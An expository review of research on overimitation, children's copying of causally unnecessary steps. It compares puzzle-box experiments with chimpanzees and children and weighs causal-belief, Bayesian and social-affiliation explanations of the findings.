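# Overimitation and the Ritual Stance Toward Causally Unnecessary Actions

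## The puzzle-box experiment and what counts as overimitation

Overimitation is copying steps in a demonstration that the copier could see are unnecessary for the result. For example, a child watches an adult poke a rod into the top of a see-through box, where it hits a barrier, and then open a door at the front and take out a sticker. On her turn, she also pokes the rod into the top, although doing so plainly moves nothing. Psychologists have studied this mostly in young children, but adults do it too. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a box of this kind as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A confederate posing as a visitor used both useful and useless steps to retrieve a reward from it. Most onlookers, adults as well as children, copied all of the useless steps without knowing that they were in an experiment.

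The term "overimitation" comes from Lyons, Young and Keil's *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), published two years after the experiment that started the research.

### Two boxes, two species

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) tested whether learners copy less of a demonstration when they can tell which actions matter. They built two boxes of the same design, one clear and one opaque. Each had a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. The front hole led into a sloping tube with a reward at the bottom. A rod pushed into the top hole struck a barrier and could not reach the tube.

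A human demonstrator hit the bolt three times with the rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the top hole. These actions were irrelevant, meaning they had no causal role in producing the visible result. She then performed the necessary actions of opening the door, putting the rod into the front hole and drawing out the reward. An onlooker could not tell the irrelevant actions from the necessary ones when the box was opaque, but could see the rod hit the barrier when the box was clear. The tube was black in both boxes, so onlookers could not simply aim for a visible reward.

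Horner and Whiten tested twelve wild-born chimpanzees, two to six years old, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and sixteen children, aged 41 to 59 months, from two Scottish nurseries. Half of each species began with the opaque box and half with the clear one. Each learner saw three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, and later repeated the procedure with the other box. The researchers measured the share of all rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

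Chimpanzees that began with the opaque box put a median of 59% of their insertions into the top hole, but only 6% when they moved on to the clear box. Those that began with the clear box put 0% there, and only 8% when they moved on to the opaque one, which suggests that they carried over what they had learned about the inside. In two control tests, the same chimpanzees mostly chose a rake that would touch food over one that would miss it, and an open route to food over one blocked by a clear panel. They seem to have known enough about contact and barriers to see that using the top hole did not help.

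The children showed no such drop. Those who began with the opaque box scored 71% on it and 80% on the clear box, while those who began with the clear box scored 75% on it and 80% on the opaque one. Neither change was statistically significant. With eight children in each order, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of seeing inside the box, but not a drop as large as the chimpanzees'.

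The children copied the adult even when she was out of the room, which suggests they weren't simply performing for her. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment, she therefore told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, explained that she would be outside and unable to see, and left. Before calling her back, the children typically put the bolt and the door back in place, which hid any trace of what they had done.

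### The definition, part by part

*'Over-imitation'*, a 2019 review by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, covers 54 studies. The few on apes that came after Horner and Whiten's agree with it. The review defines overimitation as "imitation of perceivably causally unnecessary actions in relation to the goal" of the demonstrator's sequence, and each part of this definition excludes some other kinds of copying.

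A step can be unnecessary only in relation to a goal, which in practice is a visible result. The classic goal is getting a reward out of a box, but researchers have used others. In one task, the demonstrator touches each bead to her forehead before stringing it into a necklace. In another, she turns a clock hand on a separate, unconnected box, then releases a marble that rolls down and strikes a xylophone. "Unnecessary" always means unnecessary for the result the researcher treats as the goal, and much of the later argument is about whether the child treats the same result as the goal.

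The step must also be *perceivably* unnecessary, meaning that the copier could have seen that it was unnecessary, whether or not she did. Experimenters have arranged this with clear walls, taps on the outside of a box, useless steps after the box is already open, or an efficient solution shown beforehand. However, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, warn against assuming that children understand an object because they can see through it, since they make mistakes about which actions matter even with very simple objects.

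Finally, both the demonstrator's action and the copying must be deliberate, so someone who happens to perform an irrelevant action while fiddling with a new object has not overimitated. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees, for example, frequently handled the bolt with their hands and with the rod, but they touched its middle, which the demonstrator had left alone, as often as its ends, and in no particular order. Horner and Whiten concluded that the animals were exploring.

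### Baseline and scoring

People tend to push levers and poke at holes even when nobody has shown them to. Researchers therefore need a baseline, which is how often people perform the irrelevant action without having seen a demonstration. Without it, they cannot tell how much of the pushing and poking is due to the demonstration. The baseline group also shows whether children can work out the box for themselves, and so whether its mechanism is within their understanding.

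Zimmer (2005), a journalist who enrolled his daughter in an early study by Lyons, described what was in effect a baseline from a single child. Asked to get a toy turtle out of a clear box without a demonstration, she tore off the Velcro-fastened front and grabbed it. At a later session, an adult first slid the bolt and tapped the box, and the girl copied every irrelevant step.

A baseline can also change how a result is interpreted. Hoehl and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Schleihauf and colleagues in which children performed more irrelevant actions in one condition than in another. But even the higher rate was no different from that of children who had seen no demonstration, so the researchers concluded that neither condition had reliably produced overimitation.

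Horner and Whiten had no baseline group. The clear box partly makes up for this with the chimpanzees, because they could poke into its top hole just as easily but mostly left it alone. For the children, the best evidence of copying is that they removed the bolt the way they had been shown. It could be pushed out from one side or dragged out from the other, and half of the children saw each method. The median share of pushing was 100% among those who saw the push and 0% among those who saw the drag. Children might have removed the bolt without a demonstration, but that could hardly explain why the two groups used different methods.

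Scoring is not fully standardized. Later versions of the clear box have two bolts, and a typical demonstration is to remove both, tap three times inside the top hole and insert the rod once at the front. Suppose that three children all remove both bolts and get the reward with one insertion at the front, but each taps a different number of times. Under the scoring rules that Hoehl and colleagues describe, their ratings would be as follows.

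| Scoring rule | Three taps, as shown | One tap | Six taps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion: top insertions out of all insertions | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Frequency: number of top insertions | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Capped count: bolts and taps that match the demonstration | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Binary: did each kind of step occur at least once? | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

On the proportional scale, a perfect copy scores 0.75, and a child who repeats the unnecessary step more often than the demonstrator did scores higher. If Horner and Whiten's demonstrator also made three insertions at the top for each one at the front, the children's medians of 71% to 80% are about what faithful copying would produce. Those medians are shares of insertions, but Zimmer's newspaper account treated them as shares of children when it said that 80 percent of the children had copied the pointless steps. A binary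 score measures only whether a child copied the step at all, while the other scores also reflect how exactly she copied it. Researchers therefore cannot simply compare rates from different laboratories, and Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) argue in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* that inconsistent methods make it hard to draw broad conclusions.

### What overimitation is not

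Emulation is reproducing the result of an action without copying the steps. The chimpanzees with the clear box were emulating, because they had learned from the demonstrator that the rod would bring out food and left out the other steps. Horner and Whiten object to calling this a failure to imitate, since the same animals copied the useless steps when they could not see inside. They use "imitation" to mean learning something about the form of the act itself. Imitation and emulation can be hard to tell apart. A child who taps a box with a stick might be reproducing the adult's movement or only the stick's, and some researchers would count only gestures without objects, such as clapping, as strict imitation. They have proposed "over-emulation" for copying useless actions on objects, though the new term doesn't explain why the useless steps are copied.

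Copying an action whose mechanism is hidden doesn't count as overimitation either. Children and chimpanzees acted sensibly when they poked the rod into the top of the opaque box, because for all they could tell, the poke released a catch. Hoehl and colleagues class this as learning what an object does. A few researchers have also called such cases "overimitation", so when reading a reported rate, it is worth checking whether participants could see the mechanism.

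A third behaviour close to overimitation is copying a method that works but is inefficient. The best-known example comes from a 2002 study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a touch-sensitive lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. For some infants the adult's hands were free, while for others she was using them to hold a blanket around her shoulders, as if cold. A week later, 69% of the infants in the hands-free group touched the lamp with their own heads, against 21% in the other group. The researchers' explanation was that an adult who ignores her free hands must have a reason, so using the head may offer some advantage, whereas an adult with full hands uses her head only because her hands are occupied. This explanation is disputed. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* reports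 that researchers in Leipzig repeated the study and attributed the difference to a distraction during the experiment.

Whichever explanation is right, touching the lamp with the forehead does light it. The head touch is inefficient, but the lamp stays dark if nothing replaces it. The poke into the top of the clear box is irrelevant, because the sticker comes out just the same without it. Hoehl and colleagues use "faithful imitation" as the wider term for copying either kind of action. They note that children who copy more of one kind tend to copy more of the other, so the two behaviors may well share some psychology.

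### Two ways for an action to be opaque

Much of this literature uses the phrase "causal opacity" for the lack of a visible physical reason for an action. The mechanism may be hidden, as when somebody pokes a rod into a black box, or there may be no mechanism at all. Hoehl and colleagues give the example of a person who taps on a table with a stick while a reward sits in a box on the table. The onlooker can see everything involved and understands that the tapping will not open the box, so they can find no physical reason for it. Researchers who compare overimitation to ritual generally mean cases like this, where there is no mechanism.

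Horner and Whiten's demonstrator performed the same actions on a box with black walls and a box with clear ones. The purpose of her pokes into the top hole was unclear both times, because observers either couldn't see what the pokes did or could see that they did nothing. Clear walls reveal a hidden mechanism if there is one, but otherwise they make its absence more obvious. Copying is ordinary caution when a mechanism might be hidden, but it needs explaining when it continues even though observers can see that the pokes do nothing.

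### Over what?

Some researchers object to the term "overimitation". A. K. Gardiner argued in 2014 that "over" suggests children do more than they were shown, when in fact they reproduce what they saw very precisely. The prefix can also imply that the child has made a mistake. Proposed replacements include "indiscriminate imitation" and "blanket copying". Hoehl and colleagues reply that the prefix means only that someone copies more than the situation requires, given a certain goal. They regard the behaviour as normally quite functional, and keep the term mainly because scores of studies already use it.

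That is a fair defence of the label, but it depends on the words "given a certain goal", and the researcher supplies that goal. If the child wants something besides the sticker, she may not be copying too much.

Horner and Whiten doubted that the children were ignorant about causes, because preschoolers in other experiments could tell which parts of a device matter. They also doubted that the task was too hard, because children in the pilot kept copying after the experimenters removed the bolt and the door. The children should therefore have been able to see that the poke was useless, but they copied it anyway. They may believe, despite appearances, that it does something to the box. They may want to please the adult, or to be like her. They may think this is how such a box is supposed to be opened, and that skipping the poke would be a mistake. Or they may see the poking as part of the goal,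 in which case it is useless only if we assume the goal was to get the sticker.

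## Whether children believe the useless step works

Perhaps children poke the rod into the top of the clear box because they think it helps to free the sticker, though an adult who can see the barrier may find this hard to believe. Lyons and colleagues argued in 2007 that children do hold such beliefs and acquire them by watching someone act on purpose.

### Why it could pay to copy everything

*The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues, 2011) describes automatic causal encoding, the hypothesis that children store every intentional act on a new object as causally necessary. Many artefacts, even fairly simple tools, work in ways nobody could guess from the outside, but people who know how to use them rarely do things to them for no reason. On this argument, a child who assumes that each of their deliberate acts is necessary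 will usually be right, and can use an object long before she understands it. When an adult occasionally does something useless, the same assumption leads the child to believe, wrongly, that the step is necessary.

Adults also assume that each step is necessary when they watch a colleague work an unfamiliar coffee machine, but they can drop the assumption once they see that a step does nothing. Lyons and colleagues think that children cannot, because children form the belief whether or not the evidence supports it. If so, a child who removes a useless bolt believes she has to remove it to get the toy out, and we would expect her to keep doing so even when she has good reasons not to copy.

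Whiten and his co-workers proposed a looser rule of thumb, "copy all, refine later". As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe it, the child assumes all the actions are somehow relevant, copies them at first and may drop some later. She doesn't need a definite belief about what the bolt does. Removing it takes a second or two, whereas she might not get the toy if she left out a necessary step. On this view, copying should fade as she learns more about the box.

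Gergely and Csibra's theory of natural pedagogy gives more weight to how the adult behaves towards the child. Eye contact and child-directed speech suggest that the adult is trying to teach something, which makes her actions worth copying even if they look odd. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds copied the head touch on the lamp more often from an adult who communicated with them than from one they happened to see. But it also cites an experiment in which 5-year-olds copied irrelevant actions with or without such cues, and another in which 3-year-olds copied a new action without any. Lyons and colleagues allowed that teaching cues might be a precondition for automatic causal encoding. These later results suggest that the cues can help but aren't essential.

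Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) developed a Bayesian version, in which repeated sequences and teaching change what it is rational to copy. A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose that an adult has just got a toy out of a box and pressed a lever on the way. Let *p* be the probability that the child gave beforehand to the lever being necessary, and *q* the probability that this adult would press it even if it wasn't. If the lever was necessary, the adult must have pressed it. By Bayes' rule, the child should now think it necessary with probability

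*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

With an opaque box, *p* might be 0.5. Someone who is only trying things out might press an idle lever half the time, so *q* is 0.5 and the child's probability rises to 0.67. If she gets the toy out three times and presses the lever each time, the chance that she would do so if the lever were idle falls to 0.5³, or 0.125, and the child's probability rises to 0.89. A teacher would seldom include an idle step. If *q* is 0.1 for her, a single demonstration raises the child's probability to 0.91.

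These invented numbers illustrate how this reasoning differs from automatic causal encoding. If the walls are clear and the child can see that the lever touches nothing, *p* might be only 0.05, and the teacher's demonstration raises the probability only to 0.34. If anyone then gets the toy out without the lever, the probability falls to zero. A Bayesian child should stop believing that a useless step works when the evidence is good enough, whereas a child who encodes actions automatically may keep believing it.

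### Trying to stop the copying

To test this, Lyons and colleagues gave 63 children, aged three to five, strong reasons to leave out useless steps. An experimenter first took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar clear containers, adding useless steps as he did so. With a plastic jar, for example, he tapped the side with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each container, he asked the child which actions he "had to do" and which were silly. He praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones. If a child was wrong about the jar, he got the dinosaur out again without using the feather. He also explained what "have to" meant by saying that the dinosaur would not come out if he left the lid on.

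He then brought in an unfamiliar, largely transparent object with a toy turtle inside. He got the turtle out once, using both necessary and irrelevant actions, told the child to get it out however they wanted, and left the room. Each child tried two of three such objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. The irrelevant action on the Puzzle Box was to remove a red bolt with a wand, and on the Cage it was to turn a metal basket halfway round.

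A baseline group of 62 children had the same training but didn't see anyone open the objects. Only a small minority operated the irrelevant parts, while children who had watched the experimenter did so far more often. The effect of watching varied widely between objects, with odds ratios of 147.0 for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, where the odds are the share of children who perform the action divided by the share who don't. If one baseline child in ten had performed each irrelevant action, these ratios would mean that about 94%, 71% and 36% of the children who watched performed it.

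The children who did best in training could tell that the feather did nothing for the jar, but they were just as likely as the rest to overimitate with the puzzle objects. However, the feather wasn't part of the jar. The bolt and the basket were built into the puzzle objects, so a child might reasonably suppose that somebody had put them there for a purpose. Hoehl and colleagues wonder whether children who are used to remote controls think that removing a bolt on the outside affects the reward inside. But the baseline children could see the same parts and mostly left them alone, so the demonstration must have influenced the children who watched it.

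The children did not copy every detail. When the experimenter turned the Cage by a handle near its centre, which made the job needlessly hard, 78% of those who copied the turn used an easier grip. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children store the changes an adult makes to an object but can choose how to produce them. Children who cared mainly about reproducing his movements would have had a reason to keep the awkward grip.

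#### After the study was "over"

The same children then took a second test without knowing it. The experimenter told each child that the study had finished and gave them a prize, while an assistant brought the objects back for the next participant. He then seemed to remember that the assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back. He said he was in a hurry and asked the child to check.

Copying did not fall significantly on the Cage or the Dome. It fell sharply on the Puzzle Box, but children there still removed the bolt four times as often as the baseline group. Lyons and colleagues took this as evidence that the children were not just playing along with an experiment. The test was rather weak, because only about thirty children contributed to each comparison and the change on the Dome came fairly close to significance. Most of the children had also opened these objects once before by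 copying, and nobody had shown them that the turtle would come out without the extra step. A child in a hurry may well repeat a routine that worked, whether or not she believes every step is necessary.

#### A direct warning

Another 29 children had the training and then an explicit warning. The experimenter reminded them about the feather and said that he might do something "silly and extra" with the next object too. He told them to watch closely and do only what they had to. After the demonstration, he repeated the instruction and then left the room.

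These children copied about as much as those in the first experiment. This result is the hardest to explain by social motives, because a child who wanted to please the experimenter only had to do as he said. Children who took removing the bolt to be the proper way to open the box might not have counted it as silly, but this explanation is less convincing because the training had tied "have to" to whether the toy would come out. The small sample is a better reason for caution. Each child tried only one of two objects, so about fifteen children tried each one, too few to rule out a moderate effect of the warning.

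#### Two halves of an igloo

Before they heard the warning, the same 29 children had taken a different test. If children copy a step because they think it works, they should stop when it could not possibly work. To test this, Lyons and colleagues used the contact principle, the rule that one object cannot mechanically affect another without touching it. Even 3-month-old babies react with surprise when objects seem to violate this rule.

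The object, called the Igloo, had two halves and a removable connector. The experimenter performed an irrelevant action on one half and then got the turtle out of the other. Some children saw the halves joined, and others saw them apart. The odds of copying the irrelevant action were about five times higher when the halves were joined. When they were apart, the test did not detect a higher rate of the action than in a baseline group of 25.

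A wish to be like the adult, or plain curiosity, should have led to similar copying in both conditions, so this is the best evidence in the paper that causal belief matters, though it is not conclusive. With 29 children, the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04). Children may also have seen the separated halves as two different objects and gone straight to the one that held the turtle. The contact principle has exceptions too, since Hoehl and colleagues cite three later experiments in which children copied actions that had no physical connection to the reward. In those experiments the adult stayed in the room, and some of the children also heard language about how people ought to do things.

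#### A race against a puppet

In 2011 Lyons and colleagues added three experiments and reported that children keep overimitating even when it puts them at a disadvantage. In one, children raced an orangutan puppet to get a reward. They kept using the inefficient method and lost repeatedly. If they could have dropped the useless steps at will, they would probably have done so after losing a few times.

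However, a race is also a game, and children know that games have rules. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children thought everyone, including the orangutan, ought to open the box this way, and were playing fair. The children responded to the race by going through the actions faster over repeated trials. We would expect this whether they thought the steps were necessary or thought that skipping them was cheating.

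The 2011 paper also found that children don't copy an irrelevant action if the adult seems to do it by accident. This fits automatic causal encoding, which applies only to intentional acts. But it again fits the alternatives, because children who copy an action as a rule of the game would also have no reason to copy an accident.

### Copying a step and calling it silly

These experiments inferred children's beliefs from their actions. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh and colleagues also asked the children about the actions. They tested 94 children aged five to eight with simple, mostly familiar objects. In one task, an adult unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice with a finger, lifted it off and took out a toy duck. In another, she turned a block all the way round before adding it to a tower. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck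 out, or build the tower, as quickly as possible.

Although there was no mechanism to misunderstand, 62% of the children copied at least one of the five irrelevant actions. Afterwards they saw the actions again and rated each one on a five-point scale from sensible (a smartly dressed man) to silly (a clown). On average they rated the irrelevant actions 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. The difference in ratings between an irrelevant action and a useful one from the same task was larger among children who had copied the irrelevant action than among those who had left it out.

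This last difference is small and only just reached significance. Each extra point of silliness was associated with about 15% higher odds that the child had copied. But the case against automatic causal encoding doesn't depend on this difference. If the children had copied because they thought the taps were necessary, those who copied should have rated the taps as *more* sensible than the others did, and they didn't.

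These findings don't rule out mistaken causal beliefs. "Silly" may mean funny-looking rather than useless, and the ratings came after the copying, so a child may have realized only later that the tap did nothing. Marsh and colleagues had no baseline group, though few children seem likely to stroke the lid of a box twice without having seen it done. Perhaps most importantly, their children were older than those in Lyons and colleagues' experiments. Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken causal beliefs may drive copying in children under five, and social motives may drive it in older children.

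The effect of age is a problem for the causal explanation. If children overimitated because they understood causes poorly, they should do it less as their understanding improves, but in this experiment overimitation rose between ages five and eight. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) also found that older preschoolers overimitated more than younger ones, and Whiten and colleagues saw adults at the zoo do it too. Lyons and colleagues did predict a rise from infancy to early childhood, as children come to rely more on learning from other people. It is less plausible that the same process gives adults at the zoo false beliefs about a clear box.

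Children also copied more when they watched the adult in person, averaging 2.9 of the five irrelevant actions, against 1.2 for those who watched a video. A video shows just as well as a live demonstration that a tap doesn't loosen a lid. Marsh and colleagues think the presence of a person is a likelier reason for the difference than trouble learning from screens, since infants do learn less from them but this seems to be much less of a problem by the age of three.

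They also tested natural pedagogy by having the adult look at the child for about a second just before either a useful or an irrelevant action. If children take eye contact as a signal to learn, it should have increased copying of whatever came next. It had no clear effect on the younger children, and the older ones copied an irrelevant action less when the adult looked at them first. Perhaps the look made them think about the action and notice that it was useless.

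Other evidence also suggests that children may copy a useless step without believing it works. When Kenward and colleagues asked 5-year-olds why they intended to perform a useless step, most could not say, although they could explain the necessary one. Children also copy irrelevant actions that come after the reward is out of the box. They may think such an action matters for some other reason, but they can hardly think it releases the reward.

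### When children have seen the quick way

The most direct way to correct a false belief that a step is necessary is to show someone succeeding without it. In an experiment that Hoehl, Zettersten and others published in 2014, 5-year-olds first watched an adult, who talked to them, get a reward using several irrelevant actions and one necessary one, and they copied her. A second adult then got the reward using only the necessary action. In both phases the children took their turns alone, and the experimenters had told them to get the reward however they wished.

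If the second adult also communicated with them, the children readily switched to her method. If she did not, they kept performing the irrelevant actions. Both groups had seen the reward come out without the extra steps, which shows that the steps are unnecessary, so a belief about the box should have changed in both groups or in neither. Automatic causal encoding could explain the result only if children gave up the false belief when the counterexample came from an adult who communicated with them, but not when it came from one who didn't. Children may have paid less attention to the silent adult, which would explain the result without any social motive. Otherwise, it looks as though they were deciding whose way of opening the box to follow.

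The order in which children see the methods also matters. Schleihauf and colleagues (2018) found that 5-year-olds overimitated when they were alone and could see the reward the whole time. But another group of children, who saw the efficient method first, performed no irrelevant actions. After a second adult showed them the longer method, some copied a few of her extra actions, but the group's overall rate rose only to that of the baseline group.

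If children encoded every intentional act as necessary, the second demonstration should have misled them as much as it misleads children who have seen no other. Lyons and colleagues could answer that their hypothesis is about new objects, and by then the box was no longer new. That is fair, but they would be conceding a lot, since it means that a child who already knows how something works can recognize a useless step and ignore it. Hoehl and colleagues interpret the same result socially. They suggest that a child who first sees a quick solution takes the task to be about getting the reward, while one who first sees an elaborate procedure takes it to be about the procedure.

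Children's own discoveries seem to have a similar effect. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) let some 5-year-olds explore a reward container on their own and showed others a solution performed by a puppet. When an adult later demonstrated irrelevant actions, the children who had explored were less likely to add them. However, Marin and colleagues report considerable evidence from other experiments that exploring or knowing an apparatus doesn't eliminate overimitation. This counts against the view that children overimitate only because they don't understand the mechanism.

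McGuigan and Robertson (2015) ran a similar covert test with children of about the same age as those in Lyons and colleagues' experiment, but got a different result. Most of the children overimitated during the experiment but switched to an efficient method once the experimenter had declared it over. They must have known all along, or worked out by then, that the extra steps were unnecessary. The results may differ because of what the children had seen. Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018), in *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, list McGuigan and Robertson's among the experiments that included an efficient demonstrator as well as an inefficient one. The children in Lyons and colleagues' experiment had seen only the inefficient method, so they had less reason to think another would work.

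### Where causal belief makes a difference

Children's ideas about causes still matter. In the 2014 experiment with the talkative and silent adults, children copied the irrelevant pushing of a lever and a button on the container more than they copied irrelevant clapping and tapping a tool on the hand. The same adult performed all of these actions in the same demonstration, so a general wish to be like her doesn't explain the difference. The lever and the button, unlike the clapping, might have affected the reward. As with the Igloo, the children were alone, and Hoehl and colleagues suspect that children need more social pressure to copy an action that obviously can't work.

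Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, looked for other sources of causal confusion. They gave 131 French and German children, aged nine and ten, a pipe-cleaner, a piece of string and a bottle containing a sticker in a small bucket. To get the sticker, the children had to bend the pipe-cleaner into a hook and lift the bucket out, and 69% managed it within a minute. The children then watched a video in which somebody performed one irrelevant action and made the hook. The irrelevant action was making a loop at the other end of the same pipe-cleaner for some children and laying the string in a circle around the bottle for others.

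The children copied the loop more than the circle. Frick and colleagues' explanation is that when the same tool is used for both actions, its usefulness for the necessary one makes the irrelevant one seem useful too. But the two actions differed in more than the tool. A loop at the end of a wire could pass for a handle, whereas string on a table had no obvious use, so the children may have been judging each action by how useful it looked. Under either explanation, they copied more when the action was easier to mistake for a useful one. Children who had failed to get the sticker on their own also copied more than those who had succeeded, which fits the idea that people copy when they are unsure what works. A smile from the demonstrator made no difference. Both effects were modest, though, and 74 of the 131 children overimitated, at an age when most could solve the problem unaided.

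Burdett and colleagues varied the causal and the social information together. At Edinburgh Zoo, they tested 165 children aged four to seven with Horner and Whiten's clear and opaque boxes. Every child saw two adults show how they thought the box opened. One removed the bolts and tapped inside the top hole before opening the door at the front, and the other went straight to the door. Neither adult took out a prize, so the children didn't learn whether either method worked.

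For half of the children, the experimenter first taught the inefficient adult what to do. A screen hid the box during the lesson, but the child could see the teacher and pupil and hear the taps. For the other half, neither adult was taught. The results below are for the 6- and 7-year-olds. The score counts the bolts each child removed and the taps they made, up to a maximum of six. An exact copy of the inefficient adult scores five.

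| Box | Inefficient adult | Children who used any irrelevant action | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Untaught | 20% | 0.50 |
| Clear | Taught | 26% | 1.13 |
| Opaque | Untaught | 50% | 2.30 |
| Opaque | Taught | 74% | 3.21 |

Opaque walls had a large effect. With or without teaching, these children copied significantly more irrelevant actions when they could not see inside the box, as both "copy all, refine later" and the Bayesian argument predict. Teaching also seemed to increase copying, but the evidence is weaker than Burdett and colleagues' summary implies. The difference between the taught and untaught conditions was not significant for either box (p = 0.25 both times). The clearest sign that teaching mattered is that a significant majority followed the longer method only when the box was opaque and the adult had been taught. The 4- and 5-year-olds' scores did not differ significantly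 between the conditions, perhaps because they did not yet understand that a lesson given to someone else made that person worth copying.

Only the copying on the clear box counts as overimitation. Most children of both ages preferred the short method on that box, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they encode every deliberate act as necessary. So what children believe about a mechanism affects which actions they copy and how readily they give them up. But between a quarter and a third of all the children given the clear box still used the irrelevant actions, even though an adult had shown them a shorter way and the barrier was in full view.

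## Copying to affiliate and to conform

A child who has seen the shorter method and can see the barrier, but still taps inside the top hole, probably isn't mistaken about how the box works. She may be copying because of who tapped, or because of how many people did. Psychologists often call both of these "social motives", but they can conflict. Affiliation is the wish to resemble a particular person or to be liked by them. Conformity is doing what most people do. Suppose a child watches one friendly adult tap a box before opening it, and three other adults open it without tapping. Wanting the friendly adult to like her gives her a reason to tap, but wanting to do as most people do gives her a reason not to.

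*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* gives two reasons for following a majority: people accept those who behave as they do, and what most people do tends to work. A passenger who follows the crowd off a train because they seem to know the way out is using the crowd for information, which is closer to the Bayesian reasoning described earlier than to a wish for acceptance. The paper also mentions a stricter use of "conformity", for when people give up their own preference to side with the majority. By that standard, a child who taps because everyone else did is conforming if she would rather use the short way, but not if she has no idea how the box opens.

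### What the child wants from the situation

Over and Carpenter (2013), in *The Social Side of Imitation*, argue that whether a child copies a demonstration selectively or in every detail depends on her goal. A child with a learning goal cares about the result, so she copies what works and leaves out mistakes and wasted effort. A child with a social goal wants to be more like the demonstrator or the group, so she copies faithfully even if there is nothing to learn. She can have both goals at once and need not be aware of either.

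Children may also copy faithfully because they want to learn. A child who has struggled with a similar task may trust the demonstrator's judgement over her own and copy everything. Similarly, in Frick and colleagues' study, children who had failed to get the sticker copied more than those who had succeeded.

Social pressure also plays a part in this account. Over and Carpenter argue that a child can feel it even when no adult is teaching, teasing or correcting her. They cite an experiment by Haun and Tomasello (2011) in which 4-year-olds went along with a majority's wrong judgement on about 40% of trials when they answered in public, but almost never in private.

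The account is flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact. If a child copies the taps, researchers can attribute a social goal to her, and if she leaves them out, they can attribute a learning goal. To test the account, they have to change the child's goal or her relationship with the demonstrator while keeping the box the same. *The social function of imitation in development* (Over, 2020) reviews several attempts. In one, 18-month-olds were more likely to copy the particular actions of a warm adult than those of an aloof one. But the infants may have done so because they liked the warm adult more or because they wanted her to like them.

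Two other experiments separate these possibilities better, because they changed only the child's situation. Children copied a demonstrator more closely after watching a cartoon about ostracism, although the demonstrator behaved no differently. In a 1980 experiment, 10-year-olds who expected to have to talk another child into eating unappealing cookies later copied that child more than those who expected only to "do something" with the cookies. The first group presumably didn't like the child any better, but they had more to gain from being on good terms.

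Children seem to use copying to manage their relationships. Over and Carpenter also report that 5-year-olds try to make sure the demonstrator can see them copying. How much this motive contributes to the tapping on a clear box is a separate question.

### Copying whoever stays in the room

Nielsen and Blank (2011) gave children the same information about a box but varied which adult stayed with them when they used it. Children aged four and five watched two adults get a reward out of the box. Either both adults added irrelevant actions, or one added them and the other did only what was necessary. One adult then left, and the child took a turn in front of the one who remained. The children overimitated only if that adult had used the irrelevant actions.

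Everyone who watched one adult of each kind had seen the short method work, so a belief about the mechanism can't easily explain the difference. But McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, noticed that the adult who stayed always handed over the box. The children may have been following a rule such as "do it the way the person who gave me the box did it", which doesn't require any wish to be liked.

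The result also seems to depend on who the demonstrators are. When McGuigan and Robertson used a similar procedure with peers as the demonstrators, 3- and 4-year-olds rarely performed the irrelevant actions, whichever peer stayed with them. If children copy to make friends, it is odd that they didn't do it for another child. McGuigan and colleagues suggest that the wish to affiliate may be especially strong when the demonstrator is much older and more dominant. That may be right, but then Nielsen and Blank's result could reflect deference to an adult as much as friendliness.

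### A helper and a bully

In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) tested whether children would copy someone they had good reason to dislike. Each 5-year-old coloured pictures with three experimenters. One held up her picture and said how happy it made her. The second took it, tore it up and threw it away. The third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture, and the victim went next door to carry on colouring.

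The two remaining adults then introduced a clear box of golden marbles. For some children, the helper demonstrated a long method first. She clapped, pushed a lever that did nothing, tapped a rod on her palm, pressed a useless button with it and finally used it to lift out a marble. After the child's turn, the adult who had torn up the picture showed that the rod alone was enough, and the child had another turn. For other children, the two adults swapped roles. The children were alone during their turns, and the adults had said they could get the marble however they liked. These are the average numbers of irrelevant actions, out of four:

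| Who demonstrated the long method | After the long method | After the short method |
|---|---|---|
| The helper (28 children) | 2.14 | 1.21 |
| The adult who tore up the picture (33 children) | 1.61 | 0.97 |
| Nobody (baseline, 28 children) | 0.60 | — |

Schleihauf and Hoehl based their predictions on a dual-process account of copying. When an action looks as if it could work, such as pressing a button on a container, children copy it quickly without asking what it is for or who did it. But they may stop and think if the action plainly can't affect the box, or if someone else gets the reward without it. Whether they like the demonstrator or think the action is a norm matters only when they stop and think. Schleihauf and Hoehl therefore predicted that children would copy the two adults equally at first, but would copy the helper more once they had seen the short method.

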